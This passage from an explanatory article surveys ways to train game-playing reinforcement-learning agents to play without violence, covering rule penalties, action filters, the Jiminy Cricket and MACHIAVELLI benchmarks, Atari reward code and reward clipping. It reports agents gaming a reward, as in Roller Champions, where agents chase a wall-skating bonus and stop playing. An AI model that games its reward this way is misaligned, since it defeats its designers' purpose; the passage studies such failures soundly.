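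| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rule | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| DQN with bolt | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| PPO, no rule | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO with bolt | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |

The drop in score looks severe, but ghosts account for 800 of the 1,795 points available in this maze. The DQN agent with the bolt earned about 87% of what a vegan could earn, while the one without it earned 83% of the full total. An agent that learned from screen images did about as well, with 0.0009 ghosts per game and a score of 837. (These scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier studies, which used different mazes.)

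Agents had more trouble when rules conflicted. A "hungry" rule required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, and it took priority over the vegan rule, so the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost in time. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in 3.6% of games. DQN won only 18% of games. Training from images failed to produce a good policy for this combination. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler blame the long delay between passing up a ghost and being penalised for missing the deadline. A designer who penalises deaths caused by traps can expect similar trouble.

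They also argue against giving rules strict priority, because a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions first should never leave the garage. They therefore set the penalties so that each rule had only ten times the weight of the one ranked below it. A large improvement on a minor rule could then outweigh a tiny loss on a major one.

Blocking an act still relies on correct labels. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler took their labels from the game, and they warn that a program trained to produce them would sometimes miss violations or penalise permitted moves.

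### Jiminy Cricket: a small fine against a ban

In a text adventure, the player types commands in ordinary English, so there are many more ways to do harm. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test built from 25 adventures by Infocom, a leading maker of such games in the 1980s. Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking each morally relevant event as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

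The agent belongs to an earlier period of AI. GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, suggested commands, and a Q-learning network chose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared two restraints:

- **Reward shaping** subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act.
- **Policy shaping** subtracted 10 from the Q-value of each immoral command and left the reward alone.

They tried each restraint with two detectors. One was a language model that judged the command by itself, in the form "I" followed by the command. The other used the annotators' labels, so it was always right by the benchmark's own standard. The table gives the total severity of harm to others per episode:

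| Restraint | Harm with the language model | Harm with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| −0.5 in the reward | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| −10 on the Q-value | 1.90 | 0.13 |

(The paper's text gives policy shaping with the language model a 64% reduction in harm, but the figures in its table amount to 39%.)

Perfect labels helped both methods, but policy shaping still left only a tenth as much harm as reward shaping, probably because the two restraints differed so much in strength. The agent chose each command with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the command's Q-value. Subtracting 10 from Q therefore divides the odds of choosing a command by about 22,000, which Hendrycks and colleagues say "effectively bans" it. A reward penalty of 0.5, once the agent has learned it, lowers Q by about 0.5 and leaves the odds at 61% of what they were. An agent with perfect labels learns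 correctly that theft loses it half a point, and it can still be expected to steal anything worth more than that. The experiment shows that a ban prevents more harm than a small penalty. Testing whether the choice between reward and policy matters in itself would require restraints of similar strength.

Policy shaping has the advantage, whatever its strength, of working from the first step. With a reward penalty, the agent has to commit some harmful acts before it can learn to avoid them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that policy shaping with the language model reduced immoral acts at every stage of training.

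But policy shaping has to evaluate an act before it happens. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that reward shaping has a "fundamental advantage" here, because it can take an act's consequences into account. A language model can't tell from the text "I pull the lever" that the lever opens a trapdoor under somebody. Reward shaping can penalise the agent after the person falls, and training can then lower the value of pulling the lever. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

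Neither restraint seemed to reduce the agents' progress much, but they earned less than 4% of the available points with or without one. The human walkthroughs, which include few unnecessary immoral acts, still had a harm score of 14.12 per game. Finishing these games therefore seems to require some harm, and a more capable agent under a strict ban might get stuck.

### Steering an agent after training

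The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this approach to 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. Its labels cover killing, deception, stealing and other violations, as well as attempts to gain power. Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the Q-values of harmful choices during training, much as policy shaping did in Jiminy Cricket.

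Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, asked whether the restraint could wait until after training. They trained agents only to earn points, and separately trained classifiers to recognise each kind of violation. When the agent played, they mixed two sets of probabilities:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The classifier gives higher probabilities to choices that look harmless. With α = 0 the agent plays as it learned to, and with α = 1 the classifier alone determines its choices. Values in between restrain the agent less than a ban would. If the agent in the guard example always shoots, then at α = 0.5 it still shoots at least half the time, however harmful the classifier rates the shot.

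These are the averages over ten games, with violations scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100:

| Agent | Points earned, % of those available | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
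| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

(Each steered agent targeted one kind of violation. The killing column shows the agents that targeted killing, while the column for all violations averages over the different targets.)

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their steering method makes agents behave more ethically than training them with a conscience does. The violation counts support this, but steering lost far more points. The conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points, while steering at α = 0.5 led to slightly fewer violations but kept only 53%. At α = 1 the agent's training plays no part, so it unsurprisingly earned no more than random choices did. As in the small Pac-Man maze, an agent trained with the restraint played much better under it than one trained without it.

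Steering after training is more useful when it targets one kind of harm. At α = 0.5, the agents steered away from deception scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the agents with a conscience. However, Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing tended to rise when deception fell, and vice versa, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to killing.

The classifiers raised many false alarms. The one for killing caught 94% of killings, but judging by its reported scores, only about one in nine of the choices it flagged was a killing. When a filter blocks harmless choices, the agent can lose points without any harm being prevented.

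The same method works in reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues used it to steer agents trained with a conscience towards killing. At α = 0.8 the agents' killing score rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for agents trained without a conscience. Whoever controls the final choice of action can therefore undo a restraint the agent learned in training.

### Choosing a placement

When harm becomes clear only after the act, as with a death in a trap, the restraint belongs in the reward or in a second objective that the agent learns during training. A filter could prevent such a death only if it could predict the result of each move. The drawback of learning restraint this way is that the agent has to cause some harm while it learns, though in a game the only loss is training time.

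A filter is better when the act itself is recognisably harmful, when the rules change often, or when nobody can retrain the agent. If possible, the agent should train with the filter on so that it learns to plan around the moves it can't make.

A second objective is worth the added complexity when the designer wants to keep points and harm separate and decide later how to weigh them. Giving the rule strict priority makes sense only if the agent can accomplish something without any risk of breaking it. Otherwise, a large but finite weight is safer. If preventing harm matters more than simplicity, Neufeld's results support training the agent against violations and also keeping a filter.

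A researcher who wants to know whether an agent can learn to pass up violence would do better to change the reward or add a second objective than to use a filter. An ordinary agent behind a filter still assigns a value of 13.1 to shooting the guard, and it will shoot him once the filter is off.

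## Writing the new reward in code: the Atari experiments

A researcher can change an Atari agent's reward with a few lines of Python. In HackAtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, the user supplies a file with a function called `reward_function`, which takes the game environment as input and returns a number. HackAtari runs the function on each step and gives the agent the result in place of the game's own points.

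The function can read both the console's 128 bytes of memory and a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes. OCAtari, a companion tool, extracts this list from the same memory, so the designer doesn't have to find the right memory cells. By default, the list leaves out on-screen displays such as the score and the remaining lives.

The new reward replaces the game's score, so a designer who wants the usual points minus a penalty for killing also has to calculate the usual points inside the function.

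### The Skiing example

Delfosse and colleagues demonstrate the method with a function for Skiing that rewards the agent for each gate. Memory cell 107 holds a number that counts down from 32 as the skier passes through gates. The function compares this number with its value at the previous step and returns 100 if it has changed and 0 otherwise.

The new reward also changes the goal slightly, because speed now matters only through discounting, which makes an early gate worth a little more than a late one. Delfosse and colleagues suggest changing the reward during training, first rewarding the agent just for skiing downhill and adding the gates later.

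The function has a small bug. It stores the previous number in a variable that isn't reset between runs. If one run ends with the counter at 12 and the next starts at 32, the agent gets 100 for a change it didn't cause. One unearned reward per run does little harm, but the bug could do much more damage if several games share the variable, and researchers often train on eight games at once. With one skier at 29 and another at 31, the number would seem to change on nearly every step, and the agent would get 100 each time for doing nothing. This depends on whether each game loads its own copy of the file.

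A violence penalty written like this would fail similarly. Suppose the designer in the guard example subtracts 5 points whenever the guard's status differs from the previous step. The agent would lose 5 points when the guard dies and another 5 when he reappears at the start of the next episode. The code has to check for a change from alive to dead and clear the stored status at the start of each episode.

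### Two ways to reduce shooting in River Raid

In River Raid the player flies a jet along a river, shoots enemy craft for points and refuels by flying over fuel depots. HackAtari's *Modifications*, the toolkit's list of options, includes two that bear on shooting, neither of which was in the 2024 paper:

- **exploding_fuels** makes shooting a fuel depot cost 80 points instead of earning 20.
- **restricted_firing** lets the player shoot only when facing a bridge or flying through a corridor.

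The first option changes the reward, while the second, restricted firing, changes the dynamics, because it disables the fire button in open water. The agent then has no reason to stop pressing the button. It might hold it down constantly, and would then shoot indiscriminately once somebody lifted the restriction.

The penalty of 80 for destroying a fuel depot is probably larger than it needs to be. Killing the guard opens a shortcut, so the designer has to do more than remove the 5 points for it. But the jet can fly over a depot unharmed, and destroying one wastes fuel, so removing the 20 points would take away the main reason to shoot depots. The size of the penalty matters mostly when a depot is so close to an enemy that a shot might hit either one, because it then determines how much risk of hitting the depot the agent should accept.

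Neither option makes the agent peaceful, because it still earns the same reward for destroying enemy craft. *exploding_fuels* tests only whether an agent can learn to avoid shooting one kind of target while still shooting the others. The *Doom* tasks with bystanders test much the same thing.

### The reward that ChatGPT wrote for Seaquest

HackAtari comes closest to an experiment on peaceful play in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, picks up divers, and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. The submarine explodes if it doesn't surface before its oxygen runs out. Delfosse and colleagues wanted to encourage "more pacifist behavior" by rewarding rescues. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write the reward function and trained agents on it with PPO, the algorithm used in the *Doom* experiments.

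The main text of their paper says the original game rewards only shooting enemies, not saving divers, but an appendix says that saving six divers is the only way to earn reward once the enemies are gone. Both can be true if the game gives no points for picking up a diver but does give points for bringing six to the surface. The original game would then already reward rescue, but rarely and late. In the rebuilt version of the game, the points for a kill also depend on how many rescues the player has completed, according to JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment*.

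ChatGPT's function adds up these amounts on each step:

| Event or condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The submarine touches a diver | +0.1 |
| A torpedo touches an enemy | +0.05 |
| The submarine touches an enemy | −0.1 |
| An enemy missile touches the submarine | −0.05 |
| Oxygen is at 20 or below, but above 10 | −0.05 |
| Oxygen is at 10 or below | −0.15 |

Shooting two enemies therefore earns as much as picking up one diver, and no kill is penalised. An agent that picks up six divers without firing earns 0.6. If it also shoots 12 enemies on the way, it earns 1.2. Shooting an enemy that would otherwise have rammed the submarine is worth more than picking up a diver, because it earns 0.05 and avoids a loss of 0.1. The new reward makes divers more attractive than the original score did, but it gives the agent no reason to spare enemies.

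The agent gets the 0.1 for touching a diver and nothing for bringing divers to the surface, so the reward isn't strictly for rescue either. Under the game's rules, a submarine that surfaces with fewer than six divers loses one of them, but this doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

The oxygen penalties add up to much more than any other term in the reward because they apply on every step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Delfosse and colleagues used, a submarine that needs 20 steps to reach the surface once its oxygen is down to 10 loses about 2.7 on the way up. The penalty for ramming a shark is 0.1. If the training program ends the episode when the player loses a life, as many do, the crash also stops the oxygen penalties. Surfacing is then better only if the agent expects to earn more than about 2.6 afterwards, which would take some 26 divers or 53 enemies even without discounting.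 An agent can avoid this choice by surfacing early, which is probably the behaviour the reward function encourages most clearly.

The oxygen penalties may not have applied. The function skips them if it finds no oxygen bar among the objects, and OCAtari omits on-screen displays unless the user asks for them. If OCAtari counts the oxygen bar as a display, the default settings would have removed the penalties without an error message.

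The function also has coding mistakes. It removes divers and enemies from a list while looping through that list, which makes Python skip the next item. It detects a hit by checking whether a torpedo and an enemy overlap at the end of a step, so it misses the hit if the game has already removed both. If the overlap lasts for two steps, it counts the same hit twice. The code never calls four of the five helper functions, including one that would have added 1,000 points per diver to the score.

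ChatGPT probably rewarded torpedo hits because of the instructions it received. Delfosse and colleagues say they gave it the game's objects, their properties and a short description of the game, in which the player's task is to retrieve divers "while dodging and blasting enemy subs and killer sharks". ChatGPT's reward follows this description quite closely. The researchers mention no request for peaceful play.

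### What the experiment measured

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps and averaged the results over three runs. Their graph compares agents trained on ChatGPT's reward with agents trained on the original score. It plots the game points the agents collected, with the new reward on an additional axis. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's reward function was useful and allowed the agents to learn.

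The researchers don't report how many enemies the agents shot or how many divers they rescued. A rising total on the new reward could come from either, because shooting 20 enemies earns 1 point, the same as rescuing 10 divers. A fall in the game's own score wouldn't prove that the agents shot fewer enemies, because an agent that plays badly also scores less. The experiment shows that PPO can raise an agent's score on a reward that a language model wrote. To show that the agents became more peaceful, the researchers would have had to count kills and rescues separately under both rewards.

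### Between the function and the agent

The agent often learns from a different number than the one the reward function returns. Researchers usually train Atari agents through several wrappers, each of which changes what passes between the game and the agent. CleanRL, a widely used collection of training programs, lists seven for its Atari version of PPO, and two of them affect a penalty directly.

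The first is frame skipping. The agent chooses an action once every four frames, the game repeats that action, and the wrapper adds up the rewards from all four. The second is reward clipping. In the Atari version, it replaces each reward with its sign, so any gain becomes +1 and any loss becomes −1. This lets researchers use the same training settings for games whose scores differ enormously, but it also discards the size of any penalty a designer has chosen.

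In the guard example, clipping makes killing the guard and reaching the exit count for at most 1 point each, so walking round returns 0.59 instead of 5.9. The table gives the return from shooting the guard for several penalties. In the last two rows, the short route also has a coin worth 1 point on its second step.

| Penalty for the kill | Shooting, without clipping | Best policy | Shooting, with clipping | Best policy |
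|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.1 | Shooting | −0.19 | Walking round |
| 10 | 3.1 | Walking round | −0.19 | Walking round |
| 10, with a coin | 4.0 | Walking round | 0.71 | Shooting |
| 1,000, with a coin | −986 | Walking round | 0.71 | Shooting |

A penalty of 6 is too small without clipping, but it works with clipping, because the net reward for the kill stays at −1 while the exit's reward falls from 10 points to 1. If a coin is added, the penalty no longer works, because the coin and the exit together outweigh the kill. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes no difference, because the kill's net reward is still clipped to −1.

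The same problem would arise in Pac-Man. After clipping, a ghost is worth no more than a food pellet, so the agent has much less reason to chase ghosts, and its low count of eaten ghosts might look like restraint. A penalty of 1,000 points per ghost would also be clipped to 1, the value of a single pellet.

Frame skipping makes clipping worse. The wrapper in JAXtari, which its developers document as JAXAtari, adds up the rewards from four frames and then clips the sum. If the agent kills somebody for −5 and picks up something worth 10 within the same four frames, the sum is 5, and the agent receives +1. The agent also receives the same penalty for two kills within four frames as for one.

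The order of the wrappers decides which of these problems a penalty runs into:

- **Before frame skipping.** The detector sees every frame, but the penalty then passes through the clipping.
- **Between frame skipping and clipping.** The detector sees only one frame in four, so it can miss a torpedo that strikes and disappears in between. The penalty still gets clipped.
- **After clipping.** The penalty keeps its full size, but everything else in the game is now worth 1 point at most, so the designer has to recalculate it.

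In the guard example, a penalty added after clipping needs to exceed only 1.22, compared with 7.2 in the unclipped game. A penalty of 10 would still stop the shooting but leave much less room for detector errors. With clipping, the peaceful route is worth only 0.59, so if the detector wrongly flags the first step along it more than about 6% of the time, the agent does better by standing still.

The other wrappers have subtler effects. By default, JAXAtari repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, regardless of what the agent has chosen. An agent that has just fired may therefore fire again while trying to move away, and a penalty on shots will punish it for that. JAXAtari also presses the fire button once at the start of each episode in games that have one, and discards any reward from that step. If the designer counts shots from the game's memory, the total will include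 shots that the agent never chose and was not penalised for. The environment underneath OCAtari reports separately whether the game has ended and whether time has run out, but OCAtari's code passes these two values on in the opposite order. A training program that treats a time limit differently from a death would mistake one for the other.

### Did clipping affect the Seaquest result?

ChatGPT's reward was probably clipped during training, although Delfosse and colleagues don't mention reward clipping in their 2024 paper. They trained with CleanRL's default settings and only replaced the usual game library with HackAtari. OC-CleanRL, their adapted copy of CleanRL, closely follows the original, which uses a wrapper to clip rewards, so ChatGPT's reward was clipped if they left that wrapper in place. The "clipping coefficient" of 0.1 in their table of settings limits how far PPO can change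 the policy in one update and does not clip rewards.

With clipping, picking up a diver and killing an enemy both earn +1, which removes the only way the function favoured rescue over killing. Every step with oxygen at 20 or below gives −1, enough to cancel the reward for one diver, so the agent loses about 18 points on the 20-step climb to the surface. Picking up a diver while oxygen is at 10 or below gives 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, which clips to −1, the same as not picking up the diver.

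The Skiing reward comes through unharmed. It has only one amount, 100, and turning every 100 into 1 is ordinary scaling.

The simplest precaution is to switch clipping off and divide every reward by the same constant, which keeps the numbers small without changing the goal. JAXAtari has a setting to turn clipping off, and it records the unclipped reward alongside the one the agent receives. A designer who compares the two on a handful of test episodes will see how clipping changes the reward before training starts.

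### A corrected reward for Seaquest

If the goal is to rescue divers without killing anything, the reward could look like this:

```python
def peaceful_reward(before, after):
    """Compare running counts from before and after a step."""
    divers = after.divers - before.divers      # +1 picked up, -1 lost
    rescues = after.rescues - before.rescues   # full groups brought up
    kills = after.kills - before.kills         # enemies hit by torpedoes
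    return 0.1 * divers + 1.6 * rescues - 2.0 * kills
```

The agent earns 0.1 for each diver it picks up, or 0.6 for six. When the six divers leave the submarine at the surface, the diver count falls by six, so the agent loses the 0.6 but gains 1.6 for the rescue. Losing a diver cancels the reward for picking that diver up, apart from a small difference due to discounting, so the agent has little to gain from repeatedly collecting and losing the same diver. The 0.1 is a hint, because a reward that arrives only after six pick-ups is hard to discover.

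The function has no oxygen penalty. An agent that runs out of oxygen already loses its submarine and every later rescue, so the penalty would only specify how to do something the agent has reason to do anyway.

Here is how the two rewards rank four ways of playing, leaving out discounting and oxygen:

| Way of playing | ChatGPT's reward | ChatGPT's reward, clipped | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
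| Rescue six divers, shoot nothing | 0.6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Rescue six divers, shoot 12 enemies | 1.2 | 18 | −22.4 |
| Shoot 30 enemies, ignore the divers | 1.5 | 30 | −60 |
| Shoot nothing, ignore the divers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most violent play scores highest under ChatGPT's reward, with or without clipping, and lowest under the corrected reward. The corrected reward needs clipping switched off, because otherwise the penalty for a kill would be only as large as the reward for picking up one diver.

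The designer still has to supply the three counts, and kills are the difficult one. According to the HackAtari paper, the game awards points only for shooting enemies and for bringing up six divers, so a rise in the score without a rescue should mean a kill. Counting these rises is more reliable than looking for overlapping objects, though it would count two kills on the same frame as one. The counts must be running totals that reset with each episode. The function then gives the same undiscounted total whether it runs on every frame or every fourth frame.

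The penalty of 2 is a guess. It exceeds the 1.6 that a whole group of divers earns, but the agent might still gain by shooting a shark if that keeps the submarine alive for several more groups. The designer would have to search for the right value, as in the apple-gathering game, and check that the agent hasn't just learned to hide. Learning may also be slow, since HackAtari's agents failed to improve in a version of Seaquest without enemies.

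### Editing the game itself

JAXtari makes most of this easier, because a designer can change the scoring rule in the source code and doesn't need to work out what each memory cell means. Delfosse and colleagues name punishing an agent "for violent actions such as punching" as one use. The JAXtari paper's appendices list many ready-made reward changes, and these are the ones that concern violence:

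| Game | Modification | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alien, Beam Rider, Seaquest | dont_kill | Penalises killing and shooting |
| Asteroids | dont_shoot | Penalises shooting |
| Kangaroo | dont_punch | Penalises punching monkeys |
| Phoenix | penalize_shoot_cooldown | −50 for each shot |
| Bank Heist | dynamite_penalty | −500 for blowing up a police car |
| Gravitar | sharpshooter | −100 for each shot, +500 for each kill |
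| Montezuma's Revenge | sword_kill_bonus | Bonus for killing an enemy with the sword |
| Ms. Pac-Man | fruit_ghost_bonus | Nothing for pellets, more for eating ghosts |

The "dont_kill" changes penalise both shooting and killing, which makes their results harder to interpret. In Alien, the player can use a flamethrower to drive the aliens off for a while without killing them. The penalty on shooting discourages this harmless defence as well as killing. If the agent stops firing, the designer can't tell which penalty was responsible.

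JAXtari's wrappers clip rewards by default, which can change what a modification encourages. The Gravitar reward is meant to encourage accurate shooting. It gives a penalty of 100 per shot and a reward of 500 per kill, so shooting is worthwhile if more than one shot in five kills. Clipping reduces these to −1 and +1, so even an agent that never misses makes a slight loss when the kill comes later, because the later reward is discounted. Shooting gives a net gain only if the bullet hits within the same four frames, when the rewards sum to +400 and are clipped to +1, so the clipped reward encourages firing only at point-blank range.

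In Bank Heist, clipping weakens the penalty instead. The modified game deducts 500 points for blowing up a police car, but clipping reduces the deduction to 1, which robbing one bank offsets.

JAXAtari also lets the designer calculate several rewards at once. A wrapper takes a list of functions, gives each one the state of the game before and after the step, and records their results without changing the reward that the agent trains on. Since each function receives both states, it doesn't need to store anything between steps, which avoids the bug in the Skiing example. A designer could count kills with one function and rescues with another, which would provide the figures missing from the Seaquest experiment. The kill count could also serve as the cost in a constrained problem. The wrapper has to go directly around the game, inside any other wrappers, so that it receives every frame.

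The ready-made penalties have not yet been tested as a way to train agents to play peacefully. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained agents only on the unmodified games and then tested them on modified ones.

The paper does show that such tests would now be quick. For HackAtari, a PPO run of 10 million steps took five to seven hours. JAXtari runs thousands of games at a time on a graphics processor, and completes 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average when the agent learns from screen images, or 8 minutes when it learns from object positions. Trying ten penalty sizes with three runs each would take about 16 hours from images and 4 hours from object positions, on a single processor. Scoring and timing may differ slightly from the original games, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that trained agents don't carry over directly from one version to the other. A designer who finds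 a good penalty in JAXtari would need to confirm it by training again in the original.

### Checking a reward that a language model wrote

Current models are far stronger than ChatGPT 3.5 and would probably avoid its mistakes with lists. They might still reward torpedo hits, because the game's description presented blasting enemies as part of the goal. A designer who wants peaceful play has to ask for it and define harm as carefully as for any other detector.

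JAXtari's developers used language models to check that each rebuilt game matched the original, and their procedure would suit a new reward function too. One model read the manuals and wrote down every rule, including the scoring. A second model looked for rules missing from the code and for code that matched no rule. Human experts then checked the findings, playing the original game where necessary. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo from ice blocks, the second model found that reversing the ice's direction normally removes a block, but not once the igloo is complete. No manual mentioned this, but a human player confirmed that the original game does the same.

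ChatGPT's Seaquest reward has three main faults when compared with the goal "rescue divers and kill nothing". It does not reward bringing divers to the surface, it does not penalise killing, and it gives 0.05 for a torpedo hit, which matches no part of the goal.

Before training, the designer can then test the function on a few invented steps: one where the submarine touches a diver, one where a torpedo hits a shark, and one where both happen with oxygen running low. Adding up the rewards for a peaceful episode and a violent one takes minutes and shows which earns more. The test should include the frame-skipping and clipping wrappers, since the agent learns from the reward they output.

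A reward that passes these checks can still produce strange behaviour, like the unnatural walking and crawling from other model-written rewards. For Seaquest, the designer would want to watch recordings as well as count kills, because an agent that sits on the seabed until its oxygen runs out would also have no kills.

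## Training an agent to find a peaceful way to play

An agent may never learn to play peacefully, even if peaceful play would earn the highest reward. Training strengthens only behaviour that the agent has tried, and at first the agent acts more or less at random. If the peaceful route is long and gives a reward only at the end, the agent may never complete it and so never learn its value. Researchers call a reward that arrives this rarely "sparse".

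### Why random play misses the peaceful route

Suppose the agent in the guard example has five actions, only one of which is right at each step. If it plays at random, it shoots the guard and reaches the exit in one episode out of 5³ = 125, and walks round him to the exit in one out of 5⁶ = 15,625.

With a penalty of 5 points per kill, an agent that shoots the guard and then wanders finds the exit only one time in 25 early in training. Shooting therefore returns about −4.7 points on average, and the agent soon learns not to shoot. But the first step of the long way round is worth only about 0.002 points to an agent that then moves at random, which is barely better than nothing, so the agent may end up standing still. Or it may happen to shoot the guard and then take the right two steps, learn that this returns 3.1 points, and keep doing it. A higher penalty would prevent the agent from settling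 on shooting but make it more likely to stand still.

### Atari agents with nobody to fight

Delfosse and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Seaquest with the enemies removed. The agent did not improve, although PPO did in all the other extra variants they plotted. They suggest that the reward was too sparse, since the agent could score only by collecting six divers. The corrected Seaquest reward in the previous section includes a hint for each diver for the same reason.

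When the enemies were left in and the submarine had unlimited oxygen, agents did learn to bring up groups of divers, but they also shot more enemies. So agents can learn the rescue, and running out of air was probably part of what had prevented it.

They ran similar tests on other games. The table shows average scores, with at least three people playing each game:

| Change to the game | PPO in the ordinary game | The same agent after the change | PPO trained on the changed game | People after the change |
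|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong without barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Frostbite with the ice held still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 29,360 |

(The researchers stopped a game at 50,000 points.)

A PPO agent scored nothing in a version of Kangaroo where nothing attacks the player, even after training on it. This version should be easy, since the fruit and the joey are still there to collect. But in the ordinary game, the agent had got its points from monkeys that walked up to it, so it had never needed to learn to climb.

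The ordinary score also favours fighting monkeys over rescue, by the 4.5 to 1 ratio mentioned earlier, but a player who can manage rescue can still score well. People who had no monkeys to fight scored several times as much as PPO did by fighting, although the people and PPO played for different lengths of time.

Agents learned to reach the joey when some episodes started near him. In a version called "Safe and Close", Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts and started each episode on one of three floors at random. PPO had stayed at zero when only the dangers were removed, so the improvement came from the closer start. But these agents never had to pass a monkey, and the paper mentions combining the rescue with the rest of the game only as a possibility. It doesn't show an agent that climbs when it could get a higher score by punching.

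### Hints that help and hints that take over

The designer can also keep the usual starting point and reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) did this in ordinary Kangaroo, with monkeys present, by adding a reward based on the distance to the joey. The guided agents completed the level. Ordinary deep networks and unguided versions of the same agents got fairly high scores by hitting monkeys, but didn't complete it. The researchers had also removed inputs they judged unimportant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

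If a hint rewards the wrong behaviour, an agent can pursue that behaviour instead of playing the game. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a team sport on skates. A team carries the ball past a series of checkpoints and then throws it into a goal. Agents received a reward of 2 for each point scored, and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint passed. To encourage more skating on the arena walls, the designers gave the ball carrier a bonus that rose with height on the wall, up to 0.003.

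The agents learned to collect the bonus and stopped playing the game. A reward for passing the ball failed in the same way.

The bonus is tiny compared with the reward for a goal, but an agent could collect it on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 (assumed here for illustration), 0.003 per step is worth 0.3 in total, or six times the reward for the first checkpoint, and the agent needs no luck or teamwork to get it. Each training episode also ended at the first goal, so scoring would have ended the bonus for that episode.

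Iskander and colleagues rewarded agents only for progress towards winning, and the agents still learned coordinated passing and wall skating, which they used to get away from opponents. Coordinated play took about 30 million training steps to emerge. At 12 million steps, the agents still tended to clump together in one spot, and a designer who judged the simple reward at that stage might well have added an unnecessary bonus.

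This is a reason not to encourage peaceful play by rewarding an agent for each step on which it doesn't shoot. A reward for progress towards the exit is safer, provided that the agent loses as much for moving away as it gains for moving closer.

Penalties caused a different failure in Roller Champions, where each team lost points when the other gained them. In early versions, the agents eventually stopped acting. Training became stable after the researchers masked (filtered out) moves that couldn't work at that moment, such as a dash that was still recharging. Without the mask, agents could wrongly connect these moves with penalties that other players had caused.

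### An attempt at a pacifist in NetHack

The most direct attempt at a peaceful agent in a violent game is a master's project at Queen Mary University of London. Alhamdan (2022), in *Proximal Reward Shaping with Action Masking to create a Pacifist NetHack Agent*, set out to train an agent that would keep NetHack's pacifist conduct. The project combined two methods:

- **Proximity rewards.** The agent gained or lost reward for being near certain things in the dungeon.
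- **Action masking.** Three versions prevented the agent from performing particular sets of actions.

Alhamdan ran ten experiments and provides training curves, test results and a video for each. None produced a pacifist agent, which Alhamdan attributes to the complexity of NetHack and the difficulty of keeping an agent pacifist in it.

Neither method fits the goal very closely. A penalty for being near a monster trains the agent to avoid monsters, but a pacifist often has to walk past them, and one that only keeps its distance may not get far. Masking an attack command doesn't make an agent harmless, since bumping into a small creature can kill the creature. Neither method trains the agent to survive when something attacks it, a problem experienced players solve with strong pets. The results show that discouraging violence is easier than finding another way to play that works, though one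 student project with ten experiments can't show that the task is impossible.

### From scratch, from a violent agent, or in stages

**Training from scratch** gives the agent no violent habits to unlearn, but it has to find the peaceful route by luck. Even killing can be hard to learn this way. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a *Doom* scenario that rewarded only kills. A kill takes several shots with the starting pistol, and a standard DQN agent averaged a score below one. Adding small rewards for hits and pick-ups helped a little. The largest gain came from using two learners, one to move around and one to take over when an enemy was visible, which raised the average score to about three. A designer who wants peaceful play could use the same split and train the first learner to get past enemies as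 well.

**Continuing from a violent agent** means it doesn't have to relearn how to see and move. The danger is that the agent has stopped exploring. Suppose a PPO agent in the guard example still shoots on 99% of first steps when the reward changes. If it moves at random whenever it leaves its usual path, it will complete the long way round about once in 1.25 million episodes, 80 times less often than an untrained agent. Shooting still returns 3.1, more than anything else it tries. A Q-learning agent may do better, because its old estimates for the other moves are now too high, and it will try those moves until the estimates fall.

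A previously trained agent may also have learned less about a game than its score suggests. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on simplified versions of 15 Atari games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its performance on ten of them, while people improved on 13. The agents were not retrained on the simplified games, so the results measure their existing policies, not how fast they would have learned.

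Retraining can run into loss of plasticity, where a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several causes, including units that stop responding to any input and a "primacy bias" towards early experience. It cites a 2024 result in which standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million updates on a series of changing tasks. One remedy is to reset the network's weights periodically and let it relearn from stored experience. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes this as simple, but notes that it is unclear which old weights and data are worth keeping. If the designer reuses stored experience after changing the reward, they also need to recalculate the reward for every stored step, or the agent will keep learning that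 kills are rewarded.

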